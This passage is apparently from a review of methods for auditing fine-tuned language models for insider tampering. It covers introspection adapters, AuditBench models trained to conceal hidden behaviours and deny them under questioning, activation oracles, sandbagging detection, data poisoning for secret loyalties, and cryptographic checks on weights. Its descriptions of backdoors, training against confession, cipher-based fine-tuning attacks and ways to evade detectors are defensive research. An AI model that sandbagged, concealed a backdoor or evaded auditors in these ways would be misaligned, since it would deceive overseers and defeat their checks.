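Running the 1,523 requests is still the most reliable way to measure these shifts, because the labels come from those runs. An adapter could save time when checking many fine-tunes, or cover subjects that no benchmark includes. The last column of the first table corresponds to the second use and has the lowest scores.

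### What a successful probe implies

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use probes to question a broader set of claims about self-knowledge in language models. In one kind of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and have it predict the labels of new texts. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these did at least as well as the models. A model's success at this task therefore may not show that it can inspect its activations.

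In one such experiment, Gemma-3-27B had to predict which of three ways it would resolve conflicts between what it learned in training and what the prompt claims. The original researchers reported 48% accuracy on one version of the labels, but a probe that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57%. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the texts, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

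This objection doesn't apply directly to introspection adapters. Every fine-tuned model gets the same question, so nothing in the input distinguishes a model that became riskier from one that became safer, and the information has to come from the fine-tuning. The probe of Yoshida and colleagues is a different kind of alternative to the adapter because it reads the same activations. Where the probe is as accurate as the adapter, a simple classifier can extract the information from those activations, and training the adapter did not make the label more accurate.

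Singh and colleagues also ask for evidence that a model represents its own states rather than merely reacting to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large would often be right without representing its own states. In their tests, four openly available models often claimed that someone had tampered with their activations when the researchers had only given them a leading prompt. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. On its benchmark, the most capable models show access to their own tendencies that outside inference can't explain. They acquire this ability in ordinary training, but it doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another. Neither study tests introspection adapters.

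### Written reports

Because a probe can't explain its label, Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words, again with a DPO stage. For each model and category, GPT-5.6 Luna compared the answers of the fine-tuned and original models and wrote ten reference reports. A judge then gave the adapter's report two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of the references it covered and one for how many of its claims the references supported. On the combined scores, the delta-aware adapter beat the standard one in all six combinations of model family and test setting, and both did far better than the fine-tuned models without an adapter.

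In one published example, about cyberattacks, the reference report and both adapters' reports begin in much the same way, by noting that the model still refuses most such requests. The standard adapter's report, which treats exceptions as occasional, got a 3. The delta-aware adapter's report got a 5. Like the reference, it mentions that the model still helps disguise malicious database commands and persuade someone to enable harmful macros in an Office document.

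These scores are hard to interpret because so much of a reference report describes what did not change. A report that fits any Qwen fine-tune would match a good part of it. The experiment has no baseline for written reports equivalent to the majority guess, such as submitting one typical report per category for every model. Without one, the scores don't separate what the adapter learned about Qwen in general from what it detected in a particular fine-tune.

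## Tests on models trained to conceal what they learned

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the harmless models.

An insider who teaches a model a hidden behaviour has every reason to also train it to deny the behaviour whenever someone asks. Goel and colleagues did not do this with their secret-topic models, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained the 56 models they released in *AuditBench*, for testing auditing methods, to deny their hidden behaviours. That training makes these models one of the closest published approximations to deliberate tampering.

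### How the AuditBench models learned to deny their behaviour

All 56 models come from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

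Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training against confession. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model trained on such documents starts to act as they describe when it takes the role of PRISM-4.

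To create data for training the test models not to confess, an automated interrogator questioned a Claude model that had been instructed to act out the same behaviour and hide it. The interrogator used direct questions, role-play and tricks, and sometimes wrote the first words of the model's answer. When the model confessed, another language model rewrote the answer so that it revealed nothing. Half of the test models then learned from the rewritten answers by ordinary fine-tuning. The other half learned by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which treats the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones.

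In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported how KTO affected an early version of the models. Before KTO, models that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51%. Afterwards, the rates were about 1% and 2%. Every model still showed its learned behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

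The smaller versions of the models, made from Qwen3-14B, are less dependable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them under rules fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than plain Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other 6 may have had little to find.

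### An agent with ten guesses

The auditor in AuditBench is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can write system prompts and hold conversations with the suspect model, and in each test configuration it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A grading model counts the run as a success if any guess matches that behaviour. Each tool is tested in 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

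This is a sensible way to score leads, since a company could check ten of them. But the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses, so the score doesn't measure whether an auditor could tell a tampered model from a clean one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this is hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 answers that the unmodified Llama 70B gave to direct questions about hidden quirks, and had to describe the quirk or conclude that there was none. The correct answer was that there was none, which it gave in only 8% of trials. It usually described a goal of maximising user engagement, a description that would fit almost any chatbot. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

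The most successful tools in AuditBench change what the model has to write, without using its internals. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, with no chat markers. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. Each tool also has a scaffolded form, in which another language model generates up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent gets all the results.

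| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent their introspection adapter, and the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. It succeeded in 53% with the next best tool they tested and 44% with the best white-box tool, meaning one that uses the model's activations. Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but this is a weak criterion because the adapter also produces many false descriptions.

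The six-point lead is probably too large. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of the training pairs for the KTO models used a user's message, instead of the assistant's, as the text to imitate. The models had learned to answer and then invent the user's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, which produced the figures in the table. The 53% and 44% seem to come from the earlier models. On the corrected models, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the adapter may have no real lead over a tool that only requires prompting the model.

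### Asking a second model about activations

Among the white-box tools, activation oracles did best in the earlier version of AuditBench, and they and one form of steering were the strongest in the corrected version. An activation oracle is a copy of the original language model with a LoRA adapter that lets it answer questions about activations. Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues describe the method in *Activation Oracles*. The auditor runs the suspect model on some prompt and collects its activations at a middle layer. The oracle then gets a question in plain English, preceded by one placeholder token for each collected activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the collected activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

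h̃ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The added vector keeps the direction of v but always has the length of h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, then v = (0, 0.01) and v = (0, 100) both give (3, 9).

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answers questions about hidden instructions that a model was following, answers yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), or predicts the words that came before or after the activations. Every activation comes from the original model. Training an oracle for Llama 70B took about 90 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

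Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty models based on Gemma play the secret-word guessing game. Given activations from prompts that had failed to extract the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a Llama model that follows encoded instructions without admitting it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method 52%. A black-box method that makes the model write the user's message, starting from words like "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret they tested.

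An oracle can also take the activation difference δ as its input. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The oracle identified the subject of the advice about as well as the Activation Difference Lens did, without the search for a suitable steering strength that the lens requires. Rescaling the input helps because δ is usually tiny, but it also keeps the oracle from telling a large difference from a small one. If two models were almost identical, any noise separating them would be scaled up to the size of a meaningful difference.

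The AuditBench version of the tool gave the agent the oracle's descriptions of the suspect model's activations on 50 general questions. It didn't use differences or give the agent anything from the original Llama.

### Useful tools that did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without raising the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

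In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion as a tool, the agent never used it. Scaffolding solved much of this problem by doing the work for the agent.

A noisy tool could also make the agent worse at tasks it would otherwise have done well. Petri holds long conversations that start from prepared scenarios, many of them about opportunities for sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified the models that give in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified the models that care about animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60, because it pursued suspicions based on the summaries instead of talking to the model. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those. Lamerton and Roger also had little success with Petri. Without information about whom their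 secretly loyal models served, its scores for those models stayed close to its scores for untrained ones.

The third difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder returned a latent about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tried an impossible problem.

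A better agent or a better tool might close part of the gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty vector with one from new contrasting examples and changed how the steering works. On the 28 models that had learned from documents, the agent's success rate rose from 35–39% with the old vector to 83–91%. The original tool had looked harmful because it implemented a useful idea poorly, so low scores for the other white-box tools shouldn't count for too much either. Scaffolded text completion does about as well on this kind of model, though, at 83–87%.

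### The models that resisted every tool

Average success rates differed widely between the four kinds of model. Models that had learned from documents and then had ordinary concealment training were the easiest, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. Those that had learned from conversations and then had KTO were the hardest, at 22.2%. For them, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. White-box tools lowered the success rate on KTO models by three to four points on average, whether the models had learned the behaviour from documents or conversations.

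This result matters most for tampering, since the insider chooses the training method. Text completion works so well on the document-trained models probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will write more of them when given raw text. An insider can avoid this behavior by training on conversations, and KTO requires only a collection of confessions to use as bad examples.

The model that praises Anthropic's researchers has a hidden trigger. It behaves normally until a user claims to be one of them, and ordinary chat rarely revealed the praise. None of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with ordinary concealment training. The model wrote users who said they worked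 at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

The tool had in effect recovered the trigger, which the adapter of Goel and colleagues failed to do in all 500 attempts. It succeeded even on the model trained on conversations with the loss computed only on the assistant's messages. It is unknown whether the tool would also write out an arbitrary code like the basketball model's, but this would be easy to test.

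### Encrypted training data

Fine-tuning services let customers train a company's model on their own data. An attacker can use such a service to train a model on encrypted conversations that look harmless to a reviewer, teaching it to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models, each with a different cipher, and applied an introspection adapter whose training had included nothing similar.

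Each model answered a fixed set of questions about itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the answers into five guesses. A run succeeded if a lenient grader accepted any of the five. With five runs on each of nine models, 26 of 45 runs succeeded (57.8%), and seven models had at least one success. Single answers were right between 7% and 28% of the time, so the condensing step contributed a lot.

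The correct guesses described the effect of the training, that the model no longer refuses, but none named the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages, which the training did not teach the model to write. That explanation seems incomplete, because the conversation-trained AuditBench model could write the users' messages from its training without having been trained to predict them.

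The 57.8% figure has no clean-model baseline. In one published example, the grader accepted a guess that the model complies uncritically with requests and adds no warnings. A guess that broad could well appear among five guesses about a benign fine-tune. If a customer's model triggered such a report, it would still be worth testing for refusals, which is quick.

### Many biases with one purpose

The model with 52 false beliefs about reward models is a harder case for an adapter because it learned many things at once. Shenoy and colleagues asked the open copy 100 general questions about its behaviour and counted explicit admissions. The model admitted 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. Training had directly instilled 15 of those 16, and the model had only generalised to the other.

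That is a good result for an adapter trained on models that each had a single behaviour to report. *Diff Mining* found related tokens for a similar share, about a third, but an auditor can act on a sentence such as "I do this" more easily than on the word "Kotlin". The adapter's output never included the reason for the 16 habits, so an auditor would have had to infer from the list that the model tries to score well with reward models.

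In the 2025 auditing game that introduced this kind of model, four teams investigated it without knowing what it concealed, apparently with no original model to compare it with. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four identified the hidden objective behind its odd habits. This took far more labour than asking 100 questions, so the adapter could supply a quick list of odd habits and people could work out what connects them.

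The adapter can sometimes report a hidden behaviour even when the original model already has it. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues treated an AuditBench model as the original, made new fine-tunes from it and trained an adapter on those. Every model the adapter saw had the AuditBench behaviour, and no training answer mentioned it. The adapter still reported two behaviours that the models had never admitted under questioning, in 8% and 10% of answers. The rates were 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the same behaviours after the adapter's training. If the insider had altered the model before the company saved its trusted copy, an adapter might still report the hidden behaviour, but an auditor would have to distinguish that report from false ones.

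### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute ran a second auditing game in 2025, about sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose and could hide dangerous skills from a test. The auditors had two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys, and *Diff Mining* reports that they classified only one of the five correctly. Ten detection methods, including black-box prompting, probes and further training to bring out hidden abilities, failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably.

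Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on the two sandbaggers. They couldn't score it by verbalization rate because its descriptions didn't match what the models do. For instance, it would describe a model as getting questions about current events wrong unless the prompt includes a password, which is the form sandbagging took in the adapter's training data. So they counted every answer that claimed any deliberate underperformance. These made up 33.0% of its answers, compared with a 15.8% rate of false claims on AuditBench models.

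If 33 of 100 answers from a suspect model mentioned sandbagging, chance could hardly explain the excess over 16. But the 15.8% is an average over one set of comparison models, and another harmless model might reach 33% for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of Llama 70B to use as a control. They also mention that the two sandbagging models they tested may share an irrelevant property, such as a style of answering, with the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set. For this test they switched to an adapter version that had been trained on sandbagging because it did better on these two models, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it would be on a new pair.

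One sandbagging model also had quirks that its makers had added as distractions, and the adapter often described those instead of the sandbagging. An insider could hide a behavior in the same way.

### Comparing what two models write

A company with both checkpoints can use a much simpler method than any of these. It can give both models the same prompts and have a language model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, a language model noted the differences between the two answers. A program then grouped similar notes, and a language model summarised each group as one claim, such as that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers.

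They compared this with a method that runs a third model on the two models' answers and picks the sparse autoencoder latents that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's. Both methods use only the two models' outputs, so their near-tie doesn't show that reading those models' activations adds nothing.

To check a claim, a judge applied it to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claim applies to either answer, and accuracy is the share of those on which it points to the right model. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The claim applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4% frequency) and pointed to the right model on all 17 (100% accuracy). A method that scored only the typical answer would have missed the harmful advice. The language model also reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496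 tokens to 68, which the autoencoder method did not report.

Both methods also detected an undocumented rise in the use of tables between two versions of a commercial product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of one version's answers and 13.9% of the other's.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, but this was a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers and found that the assumption never appeared, so no method that uses only these outputs could have found it. Few of the prompts gave the model a reason to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Karvonen and colleagues report that, on models of the same type, activation oracles identified the user's assumed gender better than every earlier interpretability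 method.

Looking inside a model clearly helps when a behaviour does not show in its text. Its value is less certain when the right prompt would bring the behaviour out, because AuditBench's best prompting tools found more than its white-box tools did. That comparison is not quite fair to white-box methods, since none of the 13 configurations let the agent read or even question the original Llama. The Activation Difference Lens, which does use the original, helped an agent far more than questioning both models did, but only on models that had not been trained to conceal what they learned.

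After correcting the KTO data, Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of the retrained models with the original to check for other unwanted behaviours, not to find the hidden ones. They used both the output comparison of Kempf and colleagues and the Activation Difference Lens. The invented user replies were gone, but the models sometimes made up facts they couldn't know, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has, and wandered off the subject. Someone auditing an unfamiliar checkpoint would have found these changes too, and would have had to decide whether they were the tampering itself or only side effects of it.

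## What a comparison with the sanctioned checkpoint can and cannot show

The company in the insider case needs to know whether the weights changed, what the change makes the model do, and whether anyone approved it. A short calculation on the two files shows whether the weights changed. The methods described so far, from singular directions to introspection adapters, address what the change does. Only training records can show whether anyone approved it, because two employees could run the same training on the same data, one with permission and one without, and produce the same weights.

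*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among four main threats to advanced AI systems, along with foreign states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. An insider might work for a foreign intelligence service, hold strong political views or have a personal grievance. The paper rates insider attacks as moderately likely, because legitimate access makes them easier but the threat of prosecution deters some people. It focuses particularly on executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as business. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most serious version, in which AI systems with hard-to-detect secret loyalties help a small group seize power.

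### Whether the weights changed

A cryptographic digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 256 bits long, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If the company recorded the digest when it approved the model, it can compare that digest with the suspect file's. A match means that the files are identical, so nobody has trained or edited the approved weights or merged anything into them.

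Banerjee and Aarne consider digests the most promising defence against a model swap, in which an attacker trains an altered model separately and puts its weights in place of the legitimate ones, as the insider did. They recommend that developers sign each checkpoint and check where it came from at every stage of development. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify.

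Comparing digests also exposes any change to the file, even one that no efficient test of the weights could detect. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs certain networks directly can plant such a backdoor. The proofs may not apply to backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data, and Khilar also cites an argument that an auditor can reconstruct backdoors of that type from the weights.

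A mismatch is less informative than a match, because harmless processing can also change the digest. Companies often compress a model before serving it by rounding each weight to fewer bits, and even saving the same weights in another format changes the digest. The company can rule out these explanations by applying the same rounding or conversion to the sanctioned checkpoint and comparing digests again. If they still differ, the weights have changed in some other way, but the digests don't show how much or why.

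### What the comparison takes for granted

Every method in this field, from a digest to an introspection adapter, depends on three assumptions:

- The reference is authentic.
- The copy under examination is the one in use.
- The auditor's tools are out of the insider's reach.

An insider who can alter the company's stored models may also be able to alter the list of approved digests, so that a changed model still matches its entry. To test whether the reference is authentic, the company can compare copies that different people keep in different places, such as an offline backup and a copy held by an outside auditor. An insider would have to alter every copy to avoid detection. A signature helps only if the insider doesn't control the key, so it gives the least protection against an executive. Even an authentic reference may already have contained the behaviour when the company approved it.

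The copy in use is hard to check because the server might not load the file that the auditor examined. It might also load the sanctioned weights but apply a separate LoRA adapter while running, which would leave the main file unchanged. The auditor should therefore compute digests on the serving machines, as the model loads, for every file the server loads, including any adapters.

Comparing the public service's answers with those of the laboratory copy is a weaker check. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models had a KL divergence from their originals of less than 0.006 on ordinary chat, which means the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about a tenth or less. Nobody would notice this difference by reading the answers. Serving a compressed copy of the sanctioned weights also shifts the probabilities, so a measured difference could come from compression.

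The tools need protection too, because someone who can edit the program that computes digests can make it print the approved value, and someone who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of a training run. Banerjee and Aarne call for strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. An auditor can also test the tools by running them on a separate machine and planting a model with a known hidden behaviour, such as one from AuditBench. If the tools miss the planted model, a clean result on the suspect model means little. An insider who knows which detector the company uses may also be able to train the model to evade it.

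### A small hidden change inside a large approved update

The suspect is not always supposed to be identical to the reference. The company may suspect tampering in a new version that it trained further on purpose. The weight difference then has two parts, the approved update u and the hidden change h:

τ = u + h

If u has length 10 and h has length 1, and the two are at right angles, the length of τ is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, only half a percent longer than the approved update alone. A method that looks for the largest changes will mostly describe u. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that unrelated training data weakens the readable trace of a narrow change.

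Lamerton and Roger found that dilution hardly weakened the hidden behaviour, so it may not protect the company. They mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary chat so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. The loyal behaviour appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations that met its condition, and in at most 1.5% of those that didn't. The first three rates are each uncertain by about seven points, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Questioners who knew the politician's name uncovered the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time.

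Lamerton and Roger kept the number of poisoned examples roughly constant and added more ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a few examples are enough to teach a behaviour like this loyalty. Teaching the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor, in which one fixed sentence triggers one fixed reply, worked every time after about 900 examples in the same set-up.

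If the company has the update's training data, it can screen that data for poisoned conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. Of those with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the strongest mixture, 3 of 5 in the middle one and 1 of 3 in the weakest. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But a random sample of 100 from the weakest mixture contains on average only about three poisoned conversations, and about one such sample in 24 contains none. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

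Developers routinely save checkpoints throughout training, so the company can make the approved part of the difference smaller by letting an auditor compare each checkpoint with the one before it. A hidden change that entered at one stage is then mixed only with the approved changes from that stage. Goodfire did something similar while post-training the small open model OLMo 2 1B, using the logit amplification described earlier. The amplified model gave harmful replies after only 5% of one reinforcement-learning stage. The test prompt asked for something harmful, so the result shows that refusals had loosened, but it doesn't show that the method finds behaviours nobody has thought to ask about.

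An auditor can also rebuild the approved version by repeating the approved training, then compare the suspect model with the rebuilt one. This comparison cancels most of u. Two honest runs will still differ a little because data order and rounding errors vary. The company would need several rebuilds to learn how much honest runs usually differ, and each takes as much compute as the original training.

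### A reference that already has the behaviour

If someone tampered with the model before the company approved it, the approved checkpoint and the later one both contain the hidden change h. If the approved checkpoint is θ₀ = θ_clean + h and the later one is θ′ = θ₀ + u, then the difference τ = θ′ − θ₀ is u, which doesn't include h. A method that uses only this difference can't describe a change that both models share, however sensitive the method is.

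This can happen without an insider. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could plant that many on the public web. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies screen post-training data less carefully than web data, even though an insider can tamper with it far more precisely.

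An introspection adapter doesn't subtract anything, so it might be able to report h. The best test is Shenoy and colleagues' experiment with AuditBench models as the reference. When a hidden behaviour was added after the adapter's training, 22% and 26% of answers reported it correctly, compared with 8% and 10% when the reference had contained the behaviour all along.

It is surprising that the rates stayed above zero, since nothing in the adapter's training rewarded it for reporting the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter learned a general habit of reporting, which carries over to the model it started from.

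If 8% of reports are correct, an auditor who asks 50 questions has about a 98% chance of getting at least one correct report, assuming the answers are independent. But that report will be mixed in with many false ones, and comparison with the sanctioned checkpoint can't identify it because that checkpoint gives the same report.

The evidence covers only two behaviours, both learned from example conversations. A company that doubts its reference would do better to use an older one. If that copy predates the tampering, the difference includes h again, though u is also larger. The company could also use an unrelated model from another company as the reference, at least with crosscoders built to compare different architectures, unless both companies trained on the same poisoned web pages.

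### What one report is worth

Suppose that insiders have taught one checkpoint in a hundred to sandbag, and that a company attaches an introspection adapter to each checkpoint and asks it one question. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, 33.0% of answers from two sandbagging models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% from models that don't sandbag. The table applies these rates to 10,000 checkpoints.

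| | Checkpoints | Answers that report sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to sandbag | 100 | 33 |
| Not taught to sandbag | 9,900 | 1,564 |

Only 33 of the 1,597 reports are true, so a single report raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 2.1%. Whatever the odds of tampering were beforehand, a report multiplies them by 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1. If the company already put the chance at 50%, perhaps because of a digest mismatch and an unexplained login, one report would raise it to about 68%.

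Asking more questions helps less than it would if each answer were independent evidence. In that case, 33 reports of sandbagging in 100 answers would raise the probability from 1% to nearly 99%. But the answers all come from the same weights and the same adapter, so if some harmless feature of a checkpoint, such as a cautious style, sets off a false report on one question, it will probably do so on many others.

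How suspicious a rate of 33% is depends on how much clean checkpoints vary around their average of 15.8%. If every clean checkpoint claims to sandbag in about 16% of its answers, 33% is striking. But if three in ten make the claim in 40% of their answers and the rest in about 5%, the average is still close to 15.8%, and those three in ten would look as suspicious as a real sandbagger. In that case, 100 answers would raise the probability of sandbagging only to about 3%.

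A company can test whether the change explains the suspect model's answers by comparing that model with the company's earlier versions. It can attach the same adapter to the sanctioned checkpoint and to a few dozen harmless ones, ask each the same 100 questions, and see where the suspect falls in their range. If the sanctioned checkpoint also makes the claim in 31% of its answers, the suspect's 33% is not evidence that the change caused the claim.

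### Tests that could confirm a report

The best follow-up is a test whose errors have a different cause from the adapter's. A report of sandbagging implies that the suspect performs worse than it could, and the sanctioned checkpoint can serve as the standard for comparison. The company can remove the adapter and give both models the same 400 questions on the subject. If the sanctioned checkpoint answers 80% correctly and the suspect 60%, the gap is more than six times the typical difference due to chance alone.

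Suppose, again with invented figures, that a gap like this appears in 90% of sandbagging checkpoints and 1% of others. Together with the single report, the gap would raise the probability of sandbagging from 2.1% to about 66%. If the model sandbags only when a prompt looks like a test, the questions would have to look like ordinary use.

Testing for a suspected loyalty requires matched controls, because an ordinary model can also appear loyal. Lamerton and Roger ran automated audits in which the auditor already knew the politician and the situation that triggers the loyalty. In the audits of the smallest model, the version trained to be loyal showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, while the original model, without that training, appeared to show it in 70%. Although each figure comes from only 20 conversations, the high rate in the original model suggests that a few alarming answers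 cannot establish loyalty without a comparison. Swapping in other politicians gave a clearer result for the 7-billion-parameter model. Fixed questions brought out the behaviour in 18% of answers for the politician it had been trained to favour, and in 4% to 8% for four others.

This kind of test needs too many conversations to be used as a search. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 for each pairing of a politician with a triggering situation, so 200 possible beneficiaries and 50 situations would take 200,000 conversations. If a token list or an adapter points to the right politician, 1,000 are enough. Even an unreliable lead can therefore be useful, provided that the company checks it this way before acting on it.

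### Why a report is not the model's testimony

An introspection adapter's output is a sentence in the first person, such as "I give wrong answers to mathematics questions unless the prompt includes a password". It reads like a confession because the researchers wrote every correct answer in the training data that way. The suspect checkpoint and the auditor's adapter produced the sentence together.

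We give weight to a witness's statement partly because the witness was in a position to know and chose the words. It isn't clear that either is true of a model reporting through the adapter. The same adapter makes models report behaviours they don't have, and it can describe a real behaviour in terms taken from its own training data, as it did with the UK sandbagging models. So a report's content comes partly from the model and partly from the adapter, and we can't separate the two from the report alone.

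It makes more sense to treat the report as a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. The same applies to a denial, since the two AuditBench models in the compromised-reference experiment never reported behaviours that they demonstrably had. A company that intends to dismiss or prosecute someone would need evidence that others can check without the adapter, such as a prompt that reliably brings out the behaviour or a log of an unapproved training run.

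### Whether anyone approved the change

Training records should show which data the company used, which checkpoint training started from, who ran it and who approved it. But an insider can falsify these records, so the company needs to check whether the recorded steps produce the final weights.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a way to do this, which they call Proof-of-Training-Steps. They published it in October 2025 with insiders in mind, and the auditor could be a supervisor who checks the work of a developer. The protocol covers one training step at a time, meaning one update of the weights on one batch of examples:

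1. Both start from the same saved weights.
2. The developer performs one training step and hands over the new weights with the full recipe, including the batch of data, the settings, the random seed and the hardware.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, or the last few, and leaves the earlier ones frozen.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those last layers, and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold.

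The threshold comes from the distances between honest repetitions of the same training.

Plain gradient descent shows why checking the last layer is enough. Each weight w becomes w − η·g, where η is the step size and g is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. If the developer used the declared batch, the developer and the auditor compute g from the same starting weights and the same data, so freezing the earlier layers doesn't change the last layer's update. Suppose w is 0.500, η is 0.1 and the declared batch gives a gradient of 0.20. The auditor gets 0.480. If the developer secretly used a poisoned batch with a gradient of 0.26, the developer's weight is 0.474, and the gap of 0.006 is far larger than any rounding error.

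The argument holds for only one step. After that, the developer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so even an honest developer's last layer begins to diverge from the auditor's. When Seddik and colleagues let up to four steps pass between checks, detection got worse. They recommend checking after each step, or at random steps to save money.

The protocol was tested on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. For most models, checking the last layer alone revealed the tampering when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, 50% had to be poisoned, and checking up to five more layers made the check more sensitive. A check was up to three times as fast as a training step. If the developer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times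 as large as after a single poisoned step.

These backdoors were crude. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the Llama model refused 88% of requests that contained the trigger, but also 32% of those that didn't, which any user would notice. However, the protocol doesn't depend on the backdoor being obvious, because it compares updates, not behaviour.

The practical limits are more serious. The auditor needs the same hardware as the developer. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on large models, pretraining or reinforcement learning. The developer must also have kept the data, seeds and intermediate checkpoints, since it can't reconstruct them later.

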